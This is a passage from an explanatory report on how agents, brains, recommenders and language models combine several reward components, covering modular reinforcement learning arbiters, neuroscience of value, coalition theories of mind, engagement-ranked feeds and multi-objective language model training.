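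The cake example also shows why the student shouldn't want such a bet. The bet produces a total of 30 whatever colour the cake turns out to be, while splitting the cake produces 40. Alice and Bob can each accept the bet because each expects to win. If enjoyment and progress were the two parties, the student would receive both shares, so she would be 10 worse off every time. Pitis similarly criticises the arrangement for giving poor results overall when the machine has more information than the people it serves, and recommends trying to agree on one set of probabilities.

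There may be exceptions, since people sometimes make deals with themselves that look like bets, such as watching the series tonight on the condition that there will be none next week if they haven't caught up by Sunday. But if the student is still behind on Sunday, the sensible lesson is that she overestimates how much she will catch up. That should correct the forecast she uses for both desires, but it gives her no reason to care less about enjoyment.

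Pitis asks whether there might also be an "objective" time preference that a machine should use for every component, just as it should use one set of probabilities. If so, the impossibility would disappear, because the theorem needs unequal discount factors. But equal factors don't get the work done in the procrastination example. With 0.9 for both components, always playing is worth 5 and always working is worth 3. With 0.5 for both, they are worth 1 and 0.6. Either way the agent's plan is now consistent, but the plan is to play every day, because work came out ahead only when it had the higher discount factor. A designer who removes the student's impatience for fun would therefore also have to reconsider how much a day of work is worth to the student.

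## Should each reward have its own learner?

A learner with several rewards can merge them early, by adding up rewards such as enjoyment and exam progress at every step and learning from the total. Or it can merge them late. In that case, a separate module learns the action values for each reward, and an arbiter combines those values to pick one action. Even with the same weights, late merging can leave a learner stuck between two good options, though in some simulations it also helps the learner cope with changes that disrupt a learner that merges early.

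### Adding up action values

In 2003 Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed a simple form of late merging called Q-decomposition. Each module sends the arbiter its action value for every available action, and the arbiter picks the action with the highest total. Because the arbiter receives values for every action, not just each module's highest-scoring one, it can choose a compromise. Suppose the student can also listen to a recorded lecture while she cooks, which scores 3 for enjoyment and 4 for progress. Neither module gives this option its highest score, but with equal weights its total of 7 beats studying (1 + 5) and the series (4 + 0).

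Separate modules can also have far fewer situations to learn about than a single learner. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a rabbit looking for food and avoiding a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any square, so a single learner faces 15,625 situations. A module for finding food that ignores the wolf faces only 625, as does a module for avoiding the wolf that ignores the food.

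The difficulty is that in ordinary Q-learning, each module computes an action's value as if the best action for its own reward will come next. Suppose that at eight in the evening the student can start the series, open her textbook, or wait ten minutes and decide then. Once she starts either one, her choice is final for the evening. Waiting earns nothing, and each ten minutes of delay multiplies later rewards by 0.9. The enjoyment module values waiting as though she will then start the series, and the progress module values it as though she will then study.

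| Action | Enjoyment | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Study | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Wait, if each module counts on its own favourite next | 3.6 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Wait, if both modules count on studying next | 0.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

The arbiter waits because waiting has the highest total, 8.1. Ten minutes later nothing has changed, so it waits again, and the evening passes without either reward. Russell and Zimdars called this mistake the illusion of control. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a trap an attractor and traces it to the order of two operations. Each module takes the maximum of its own values for the next action, and the arbiter adds these maxima. The agent can take only one action, so the sum is too high when the modules disagree about which action is best. The arbiter should instead add the modules' values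 for each action and then take the maximum.

They compare the result to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and water, but the student's options aren't tied, since studying is clearly better than watching. Adding randomness doesn't help. She gets stuck whenever the discount factor is above two thirds, because waiting then scores more than 6. Patience makes her delay worse, whereas the hyperbolic procrastinator puts things off because she is impatient.

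Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't occur if, for every module, no action is worse than losing a turn. That condition rarely holds. It fails for the student's enjoyment module, where studying is worth 1 and losing a turn is worth 3.6. It also fails in most tasks that involve moving around, because a step towards food can be a step away from water.

Russell and Zimdars's remedy is for each module to learn from what the agent actually does. A learning rule called Sarsa replaces the value of the module's own best next action with the value of the action the arbiter really takes next:

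new estimate = r + γQ(next state, action actually taken there).

Suppose the student's modules begin with the mistaken values for waiting, and each new estimate completely replaces the old one. Each time she waits and then chooses to wait again, both modules multiply their values for waiting by 0.9, so the total falls from 8.1 to 7.29, 6.56 and then 5.90. She chooses to wait a fourth time just before the total reaches 5.90. After that wait, studying scores higher, so she opens her textbook. Because the next action is now studying, the total for waiting drops to 5.4, its correct value.

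This repair makes the two designs equivalent if every module sees the whole situation and uses the same discount factor. Laroche and colleagues prove that the modules' Sarsa updates then add up to exactly the update a single Q-learner would make from the summed reward. If the modules see only part of the situation, which is what made them small, they may never settle on stable values, because the arbiter's choices depend on things they can't see.

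Unequal discount factors also break the equivalence. Pitis's procrastinating agent would still play every day under this rule, because although Sarsa corrects each module's prediction of what the agent will do, playing today beats working today whatever the prediction.

Another fix is to train the modules as if all future actions will be random. This also removes attractors, but it makes the learner short-sighted. On a simplified version of the game *Ms. Pac-Man*, Laroche and colleagues found that modules trained as if their own preferred actions would be followed became very unstable when noise was added. Modules that learned from the arbiter's actual choices scored about as well without noise and handled noise much better.

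Even a repaired sum can't give one reward strict priority over another. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids this limitation by transforming the modules' rewards and values before adding them. The lower-priority modules can then choose only among actions that are good enough for the higher-priority ones.

### Letting the module with most to lose decide

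In *W-learning*, Humphrys (1995) proposed an arbiter that picks one module's action without adding anything up. Each module proposes its highest-valued action, and the module that would lose most if its action weren't taken wins. A module's action values already contain the information this needs. Humphrys explains in a later paper that they show how strongly a module prefers an action as well as which action it prefers, and so where it can compromise.

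A module learns its W-value, the strength of its claim in a given state, by experiencing what happens when another module wins. The loss on each such occasion is

Q(favourite action) − [r + γ × the best action value in the next state],

where r is the reward it got from the other module's action. Suppose the series wins at first. The progress module loses 5 each time, so its W-value climbs towards 5 and it takes over. The enjoyment module then loses 3 each time, because studying gives it 1 instead of 4. Its W-value climbs towards 3 and stops there, so the student goes on studying.

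A module's W-value doesn't change while the module is winning. If it did, it would sink towards zero, because the winner loses nothing, and control would pass back and forth forever. But then a module might take the lead after one unusually bad experience and never lose it. To prevent this, Humphrys chooses winners partly at random in the beginning, so that each module gets a few more readings.

With two modules and two options, W-learning picks the same option as adding up the action values, but with three modules it may not. If the student's roommate wants to watch too, a module for company might score the series at 3 and studying at 0. The series then has the higher total, 7 to 6. W-learning still picks studying, because the progress module would lose 5 if the student watched the series, while the other two would lose only 3 each if the student studied. This rule is sensible for an animal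 that has to stop whatever it is doing when it sees a predator, but it can leave several moderate desires unsatisfied for a long time.

W-learning also never chooses the lecture in the kitchen, because no module proposes it. For the same reason, it never gets stuck waiting in the example above. It is still partly subject to the illusion of control, because the formula assumes that a losing module will control the actions from the next step on. A module that loses every night therefore underestimates its loss.

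Humphrys's *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (1996) compares eight ways of choosing between modules, some of them centralised and cooperative. His *Multi-Module Reinforcement Learning* describes one alternative, Long-Ji Lin's 1993 design, in which a controlling learner learns which module to follow in each state. This is easier than learning which action to take, because the modules have already learned sensible actions.

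### Why no arbiter can be fair to every module

Adding action values and comparing losses both depend on the modules' units. If we score progress out of 50 instead of 5, the progress module's possible loss becomes 50, and it outweighs the other modules almost every time.

An arbiter could ignore the numbers and use only each module's ranking. Suppose the student's third option is a walk, and she has modules for enjoyment, progress and health:

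| Module | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | series | walk | study |
| Progress | study | series | walk |
| Health | walk | study | series |

Two of the three modules prefer the series to a walk, two prefer a walk to studying, and two prefer studying to the series. Majority voting therefore can't settle on an option, because each one loses to another.

In 2006 Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas showed that no cleverer rule can solve the problem completely. Their argument applies Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to the modules of one agent. Simpkins and Isbell list five conditions that a good arbiter should meet:

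- Universality: it works for any set of modules.
- Unanimity: if every module prefers an action, the agent takes it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the choice between two actions doesn't depend on how the modules value a third.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one module's action values by a constant doesn't change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no module always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no arbiter meets all five conditions. Q-decomposition is not scale-invariant. Rescaling doesn't affect the Nash product, but it only works for modules whose action values are positive and have a meaningful zero.

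The theorem matters most when nothing fixes the modules' scales relative to each other. If the scales are comparable, the arbiter doesn't need scale invariance, and a sum satisfies the other four conditions. Comparable scales seem plausible for hunger and thirst, since an animal whose hunger was far out of proportion to its thirst would probably not live long. It is less clear what would have made the scales of exam progress and television comparable. If different programmers wrote a machine's modules, someone has to set the relative scales deliberately.

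Bhat and his co-authors recommended giving up non-dictatorship and adding a "benevolent dictator" to choose between modules. Simpkins and Isbell built one, called Arbi-Q. Its structure is much the same as Lin's design, but its controlling learner, the arbiter, has its own reward. In their test, the food module got 1 for eating and −0.1 for any other step, while the wolf module got −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for any other step. The arbiter got 1 for food, 0 for the wolf, and 0.5 for a step with neither. When the researchers multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, a Q-decomposition agent scored lower, but Arbi-Q did as well as before.

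The comparison favours Arbi-Q, because its arbiter learned directly from the score that the researchers used to judge both agents. The design also moves the trade-off between desires into the arbiter's single reward, where somebody still has to decide that a meal is worth twice as much as a safe step. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Gupta, Anand and colleagues, uses larger neural networks to address the same problem of combining separately written modules with incomparable scales.

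### One network or four

Separate modules might be worth the trouble if they learned better. Dulberg and colleagues tested this on simulated animals with four bodily needs. Each animal lived on a grid with one resource concentrated in each corner. It could see its immediate surroundings and its internal level for each need. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and dropped a little at every step, so an animal that stayed in one corner would satisfy one need and neglect the rest. Each animal had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn to manage all four.

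One version of the simulated animal had a single neural network, trained on a reward that combined the four needs. The other had four smaller networks, each trained on a reward for one need, and an arbiter that added up their action values. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so the one with four networks had no advantage in size.

Learners usually need to try random actions at first, or they settle for the first tolerable routine they find. Dulberg and colleagues made every early action random, then reduced the share of random actions to 1% over a period ranging from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single network did better with a longer period. The modular animal did well with any period, and with a period of one step it equalled or beat the best single networks. They suggest that each module explores while another is in control. For example, while the water module steers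 the animal to water, the food module learns what lies on the way.

In another experiment, halfway through the animal's life, the researchers fixed the fourth internal level at 20, far above any value the networks had encountered. The animal could no longer change that level. The single network stopped regulating the other three needs properly and showed no clear recovery, while the modular animal kept regulating them with almost no disruption.

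Part of that difference may come from the reward formula rather than the number of networks. The single network learned from Keramati and Gutkin's combined drive, in which a large deviation in one need shrinks the reward for correcting another. With the fourth level stuck 15 units too high, correcting a shortage of one unit earns about 0.002 instead of 1, while the modules' separate rewards stay the same. Training a single network on the plain sum of the four separate rewards could show how much the architecture contributes.

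A longer paper from the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested more environments and found that modular animals also coped better as the number of needs grew. It attributes the benefits to this built-in exploration and to more efficient representations. It also suggests that these benefits may help explain why people have so often described themselves as having several selves.

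These toy worlds leave out most of what makes human conflict hard. The four needs shared the same set point, starting level and reward formula, so their values were in the same units and could be added directly. Resources never ran out. The discount factor was 0.5, so a reward five steps away counted for only 3% of its value, and a desire like passing next month's exam would have had almost no influence. Standard deep Q-learning values each module's actions as if that module's best action will always follow, which can create the illusion of control, but the low discount factor may have protected the modules from it. In the student's example, waiting scores only 4.5 at that factor, and she starts studying at once. Exploration was also safe, whereas an animal that followed its thirst past a predator's den might learn something useful about the den but might also be killed.

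*On the duality of pain and pleasure processing* (2025), a preprint, instead uses a pleasure module for reward and a pain module for punishment. The pleasure module values a move by the best outcome that could follow it, and the pain module by the worst. Suppose a corridor leads to one door with a prize of 10 and another with a penalty of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the pleasure module values the corridor at 9 and the pain module at −9. A single learner that expects to pick the prize door also values the corridor at 9, but that value doesn't reflect the penalty behind the other door.

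In grid worlds that changed over time, the two-module agents did better than single learners. They could raise one set of values and lower the other without interference, and a mood-like mechanism could shift control between the modules when conditions changed. Neither module learns from what the arbiter will actually do, contrary to Russell and Zimdars's advice. But that advice is about finding the best policy in a stable world, and a pessimistic module may be worth having when the world can change.

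### Immediate and delayed rewards in the brain

Simulations can show that modules would be useful to an animal, but not that brains have them. The best-known attempt to find separate systems for impatience and patience is *Separate neural systems value immediate and delayed monetary rewards* (2004). McClure, Laibson and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen, to scan people as they chose between smaller amounts of money sooner and larger amounts later. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, 14 volunteers chose between gift certificates worth $5 to $40, with waits of two to six weeks for the larger ones.

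Parts of the limbic system, a group of regions involved in emotion and reward, were more active when one of the options was available immediately. The lateral prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex, which contribute to planning and calculation, were about equally active whatever the delay. When people chose the later reward, the prefrontal and parietal regions were more active relative to the limbic ones. This looks like quasi-hyperbolic discounting split between two brain systems, one that discounts steadily and another that adds weight to anything immediate. McClure, Ericson and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (2007), when thirsty people chose between amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes.

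A simpler explanation for the limbic activity is that it tracks value in general, rather than immediate rewards in particular. People value $20 today more than $20 in two weeks, so a choice that includes an immediate reward is usually worth more to them, and a region that tracked general value would also respond to it more strongly.

Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, tested that explanation. Participants chose between a fixed amount of money now and a later amount that varied in size and delay. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how quickly they discounted future money, then looked for brain activity that fell at the same rate as the delay grew. If the limbic regions were an impatient system, their response to delayed money should have fallen faster than the person's own valuation. Instead, activity in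 the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex tracked the delayed reward's value to that person. These were among the regions that the two-system account had labelled impatient.

This is strong evidence against a region that responds only to immediate rewards. It is weaker evidence against any special response to immediacy, because every choice in the experiment included an immediate option, so there were no choices without one for comparison.

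### One value signal, several, or none

In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel studied a conflict closer to the student's. They asked 37 dieters to rate foods separately for taste and health, and then to choose between each food and one they had rated as neutral. The dieters knew they might have to eat what they chose. Some regularly turned down tasty but unhealthy food, and others mostly chose by taste.

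In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much the person wanted the food. This activity reflected both taste and health in the dieters with more self-control, but only taste in the others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people used self-control, and its activity was linked to activity in the ventromedial region. Hare and his co-authors concluded that the brain has a common value signal, and that self-control works by changing what goes into that signal.

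In this report's terms, taste and health are components, the ventromedial region adds them up, and the dorsolateral region helps set the weight on health. That would be a merged value with an adjustable weight, with no need for a patient self to overpower an impatient one. But the researchers sorted the dieters by their choices, so if the ventromedial region tracks whatever a person ends up wanting, it was bound to reflect health in those who chose healthy food. The link between the two regions is also a correlation, so it can't establish that one adjusts the other.

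Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv questioned the idea of a common currency in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021). They accept that many neurons respond more when an option is worth more to the animal, but these neurons might be tracking something correlated with value in the experiment, such as attention or the likelihood of a particular action. They propose instead that brains learn policies directly. If opening the laptop after dinner has usually turned out well, the student becomes more likely to open it, without her brain calculating what the evening is worth. In that case, an arbiter would have no action values to add up, and neither early nor late merging would describe her correctly.

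Scanners are also too coarse to settle the matter. A typical scan averages over blocks of tissue a few millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. If half of the neurons in a block responded only to taste and the other half only to health, the block's activity would rise with the sum of the two and look exactly like a single value signal, even though no neuron combined them.

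The evidence no longer favours two rival systems neatly divided between immediate and later rewards. Activity in several brain regions tracks something close to overall value, but researchers still disagree about whether the brain computes that quantity and uses it to choose, or whether it only appears when an experimenter averages over many signals. The student has one body, so her desires must come together somewhere before she picks up the remote control or the textbook, but nobody has yet shown where.

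### Minds as coalitions

Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, expect minds to consist of many parts that compete or bargain. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), Jan Kulveit starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and acts to make some of its predictions come true. He suggests that a mind contains many semi-independent parts that work this way, and that what a person wants results from how these parts interact, so no single part need contain a complete statement of her preferences.

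Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, explains how such parts could grow from learning. A shard is a set of influences on decisions that becomes active in certain situations because it led to reward in similar ones. In their example, a baby drinks some juice, and the reward strengthens the thoughts and movements that came just before, so the baby later reaches for juice on seeing it. Other rewarded experiences produce other shards, and shards active at the same time compete or cooperate.

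On this view, the number of reward signals doesn't determine the number of desires. A learner with one merged reward could still develop one shard that is active in front of the television and another that is active in the library. Merging the rewards therefore might not produce the single coherent agent the designer wanted.

Steven Byrnes's account has fewer independent parts than the word "coalition" suggests. *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* describes the brain as a reinforcement learner that models the world and uses valence, roughly how good or bad the current thought seems, as a control signal. A thought with positive valence tends to stay and lead to action, while one with negative valence gives way to another. The student might find "watch an episode" attractive and "watch an episode with the exam so close" unpleasant. Her conflict would then be switching between two thoughts about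 the same evening, with one signal scoring both.

The obvious objection to coalition theories is that one can describe anything as a coalition. For example, one can describe a thermostat set to 20°C as two parts, one that heats below 20°C and one that cools above it. That description predicts every click of the switch, even though there is only one switch. Any reward can likewise be split into two rewards that add up to it, in infinitely many ways. By Laroche and colleagues' theorem, modules trained on any such pair can make exactly the same choices as a single learner. Steady behaviour in a familiar setting therefore can't show that someone is made of parts.

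A coalition theory makes definite predictions only if it specifies what the parts can do. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth considers a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose the student's enjoyment and progress modules each have this veto. She then keeps whichever plan she started with. If she has planned an evening with the series, which scores (4, 0), enjoyment vetoes a switch to studying, which scores (1, 5). If she has planned to study, progress vetoes a switch to the series.

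Someone with a single ranking might do the same if the two evenings were exactly tied. A small bonus would distinguish the two cases. If the evening of study came with a takeaway, so that it scored (1.5, 5), the person with a single ranking would choose to study, but the committee would still refuse to give up the series. A student who disliked changing plans might also refuse, so the test needs a second offer, such as a slightly better series that also teaches her something for the exam. The committee would accept that offer because both modules gain, whereas the student who disliked changing plans might turn it down.

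Wentworth later doubted that such a committee would last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that its members can often do better by agreeing in advance to changes that one of them would otherwise veto. The member for enjoyment might accept study on some evenings in return for the series on others. The more of these deals the members make, the more the committee behaves like a single agent with fixed weights.

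## How do recommenders and language models make these trade-offs?

The software that picks the student's next video and the chatbot that helps her revise both have to combine several signals into one decision. Their designers can usually state what the components are and whether the weights came from the designers themselves, from users or from data, whereas researchers can only guess at the components and weights in a brain.

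### Why longer sessions can leave a user worse off

A recommender chooses and ranks what each user sees, and most learn from engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even when a platform's only goal is to make its users happy. The paper compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have eaten them while hoping someone would take the bowl away.

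In their model, a user sees one item after another, and each item has one value for an impulsive self and another for a reflective self. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next item without thinking about it. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, which is the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. On average,

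welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wants to see and the second covers those she sees after she has had enough. If her welfare from a visit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content on offer | p | q | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
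| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat hard to stop | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Hard to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Hardest to stop | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A session of ten items can therefore be worth 10 to her or nothing, and a platform that measures only session length can't tell which. If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop consuming, engagement rises steadily until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can vary only p, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare.

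They call p "moreishness", and they don't assume that more of it is always bad, because content that is hard to stop may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, with q at 0.8. Her welfare then peaks at 6.5, when p is about 0.55 and she sees 6.2 items. Engagement peaks when p is about 0.90, where she sees 14.5 items and her welfare is zero. Engagement is a good guide to her welfare until p reaches about 0.55, after which it is misleading.

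The student's exam enters this model through W, because she could be studying instead. If W rises from 1 to 1.5 in the week before the exam and p is 0.5, her viewing record doesn't change and she still watches 6 items on average, but her welfare drops from 4 to 1.

The model is theoretical and was not fitted to anybody's behaviour. It assumes that the user can judge what a visit is worth to her on average, which a naive user can't. It also gives the impulsive self's enjoyment no weight in her welfare, a choice tied to the question of which self an assistant should serve. The model does show that good intentions aren't enough, because a charity that built a browser plug-in to re-rank her feed would make the same mistake if it had only her clicks to learn from.

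### What Twitter users said they wanted

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted how likely each tweet was to get ten kinds of engagement, such as a reply, a retweet or a pause of at least two minutes. The code the company published that year combined these predictions in a weighted sum, with weights of 13.5 for a reply, 0.5 for a "like" and −369 for a complaint to the moderators. Users did not set these weights. According to the accompanying notes, the engineers first chose weights that made each kind of engagement contribute about equally, then adjusted them to improve the platform's own metrics.

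In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared that ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. The comparison therefore holds constant whom people chose to follow.

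The table gives the difference that the algorithm made, in standard deviations of the chronological list.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anxiety expressed in the tweet | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed in the tweet | +0.22 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
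| Reader's opinion of their own side afterwards | +0.08 |

Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. But earlier randomized experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological list, so anyone who judged the ranking by time spent would have considered it an improvement.

Milli and colleagues built a third list for each person from the collected tweets that person had rated highest, which in effect lets users set the weights. This list had less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may have shown people more of what they already agreed with. The researchers conclude that a ranking should balance engagement and stated preference, but someone still has to choose the balance.

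In the survey, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter. Their answers compare tweets with other tweets, so the platform can't use them to identify a user who would rather have closed the app and studied. In the two-selves model, the platform can learn something about v from these answers but nothing about W.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) use a richer set of components, the basic human values that posts express. They labelled these values in posts from the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and related them to how strongly the algorithm amplified each post. They attribute the mismatch between what the algorithm amplified and people's stated values to tensions within engagement.

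### Adding other signals to the ranking score

Some platforms now use viewers' stated opinions as well as their behavior. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in a 2021 company post that YouTube asks some viewers to give videos they have watched one to five stars. It counts watch time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five stars, and it trains a model to predict the ratings of viewers who weren't asked. This component of the final score comes from users, but YouTube still decides its weight.

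An experiment at Facebook, which Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel described in the *New York Times* in 2020, shows how a platform may choose that weight. Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict their answers, and moved the "bad" posts down the feed. People saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting such posts less strongly, which left more of them in the feed but did not reduce visits. Facebook adopted this version, so the company decided how much weight to give its users' judgments.

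A recommender can also measure whether people come back. Milli and colleagues mention one by Agarwal and co-authors that is designed to infer users' reflective preferences from when they return to the platform. This fits the two-selves model, in which the impulsive self controls how long a session lasts, but only the reflective self decides whether to start one. Returning is weak evidence of how much a person values a visit, though. In the first table, the student returns whether a visit is worth 1 or 5 to her, and stops only when it would leave her worse off than staying away.

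### Four ways to train a language model on several rewards

A recommender's reward components are mostly determined by what it can measure. The designers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, choose theirs deliberately, and common choices are helpfulness, honesty and safety. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its designers adjust it using comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same question. A reward model is a network trained on these comparisons to give the preferred answer a higher score.

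**A weighted sum** is the most direct method. The designers train one reward model for each component. The language model writes an answer, each reward model scores it, and the program adds up the weighted scores. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes answers with high totals more likely. The designers have to fix the weights before training and retrain the model to try different ones.

**A constraint on harm** replaces the fixed weight with a limit. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Josef Dai and colleagues had people judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. The language model maximizes its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit. The training program subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below.

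Suppose the limit is 0, a full answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, and a cautious answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. When λ, the weight on harm, is 0, the model gives full answers, so the average cost is 2 and λ rises. Once λ passes two thirds, the cautious answer scores higher, because 3 + λ is then more than 5 − 2λ. The average cost then falls below the limit, and λ comes down again. It settles around two thirds, a value learned from the data under the limit that the designers chose. Because the limit applies to the average, the model could satisfy it by giving full answers a third of the time, even though each one exceeds the limit. Any constraint on expected totals has this loophole.

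**Averaging parameters** puts off the choice of weights until after training. The designers copy one starting model several times and train each copy on a single component. They then average the copies, parameter by parameter. If some parameter is 0.20 in the helpful copy and 0.30 in the honest one, equal weights give 0.25. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues found in *Rewarded soups* (2023) that copies of the same starting model usually stay similar enough for their averages to work well. A user who wants more honesty needs only a new average, which takes far less computation than new training. However, the designers have to train and store a model for every component.

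**Separate output heads** keep most of the model shared. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, give a single network several final layers, or heads, one for each component. Each head turns the network's internal state into a score for every possible next token. During training, each comparison adjusts the shared part of the network and only the head for its own component, so comparisons about honesty don't change the helpfulness head. To answer a question, the program takes a weighted sum of the heads' scores and converts it into probabilities with softmax.

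For example, suppose the next word could be "certainly" or "probably". The helpfulness head scores them 2 and 1, and the honesty head scores them 0 and 3. Weighting the heads equally gives average scores of 1 and 2, so the model writes "probably" 73% of the time. It would write "probably" 27% of the time with the helpfulness head alone and 95% with the honesty head alone. Anyone running the model can change the weights between answers. Combining two heads took 13% more time and 7% more memory than running an ordinary model.

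Shen and colleagues compared three of these methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They gave the components equal weight throughout.

| Method | When someone can set the weights | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| Weighted sum of reward models | before training | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
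| Averaged parameters | after training | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 |
| Separate heads, combined | while the model is answering | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

The weighted sum produced the most helpful model, but it was less honest and less truthful than the starting model. Equal weights on the rewards didn't lead to equal improvements, perhaps because helpfulness was the easiest score to raise. The declines can't be attributed to the sum itself, because that model also learned with a different algorithm. MODPO, an earlier method, also combines weighted objectives in a single head, but it learns directly from comparisons, as the other two methods do. It improved all three scores, to 0.618, 0.348 and 0.233.

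### When helpfulness and honesty disagree

In the same data, helpfulness and honesty conflict in 24.2% of the samples, even though their correlation is 0.715, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Both can be true because a correlation mostly reflects the difference between good answers and bad ones. A careless answer tends to be both unhelpful and inaccurate. One of the questions asks how to scan files for credit card numbers. The helpfulness head produced a usable script, but the script printed to the screen the card numbers it found. The honesty head's answer recorded only where the files were and included a warning against storing the numbers. Combining the two gave a better answer than either alone. Helpfulness and honesty do trade off on another question, which asks what Real Madrid's president thinks about Ronaldo's contract. The helpfulness head's answer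 included speculation about Ronaldo's future that went beyond the passage provided, while the honesty head's answer kept to the passage and offered less interpretation.

Shen and colleagues then built a set of 7,500 comparisons, each between a more helpful answer and a more honest one. Either answer may be the preferred one.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 | 0.304 |
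| One head, all comparisons pooled | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| One head, weighted objectives (MODPO) | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| Averaged parameters | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| Helpfulness head alone | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| Honesty head alone | 0.605 | 0.360 |
| Both heads, equal weights | 0.612 | 0.353 |

The pooled model learned from comparisons that weren't labelled by component. For every pair that trained it to prefer the helpful answer, another trained it to do the opposite. The model ended up far worse on both components than when it started, so the contradictory training must have damaged it rather than just cancelling out. On the full data, where the components agree on about three quarters of the samples, the same pooled training had seemed to do no damage, with scores of 0.604 and 0.306. An average over all questions therefore hides the results on those where the components conflict.

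The starting model has exactly the same scores in this comparison as in the previous one, which suggests that the researchers used the 7,500 pairs to train the models and did not change the test questions. If so, the low scores measure the effect of training only on conflicts, which is harsher than training on any realistic dataset.

Although the result often favours separate heads, it is better evidence for recording which desire each comparison was about. Averaged parameters and weighted objectives did almost as well as the combined heads, and the differences between them are about the size of the variation from run to run. The method that failed had no such record. A machine that learns from the student would make the same mistake if it pooled "she preferred this because it was fun" with "she preferred this because it helped her revise" and kept only "she preferred this".

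The scores came from reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a public data set of ratings produced by a language model. They can be compared only within a column. An honesty score of 0.353 doesn't mean that people found 35% of the answers honest, and the table doesn't show that the model is less honest than helpful. Ratings of more subjective components, such as whether an answer is engaging, raise similar doubts. When three people judged 100 of the starting model's solutions to mathematics problems, one found 39% of them engaging and another found 80% engaging.

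### How much the weights change

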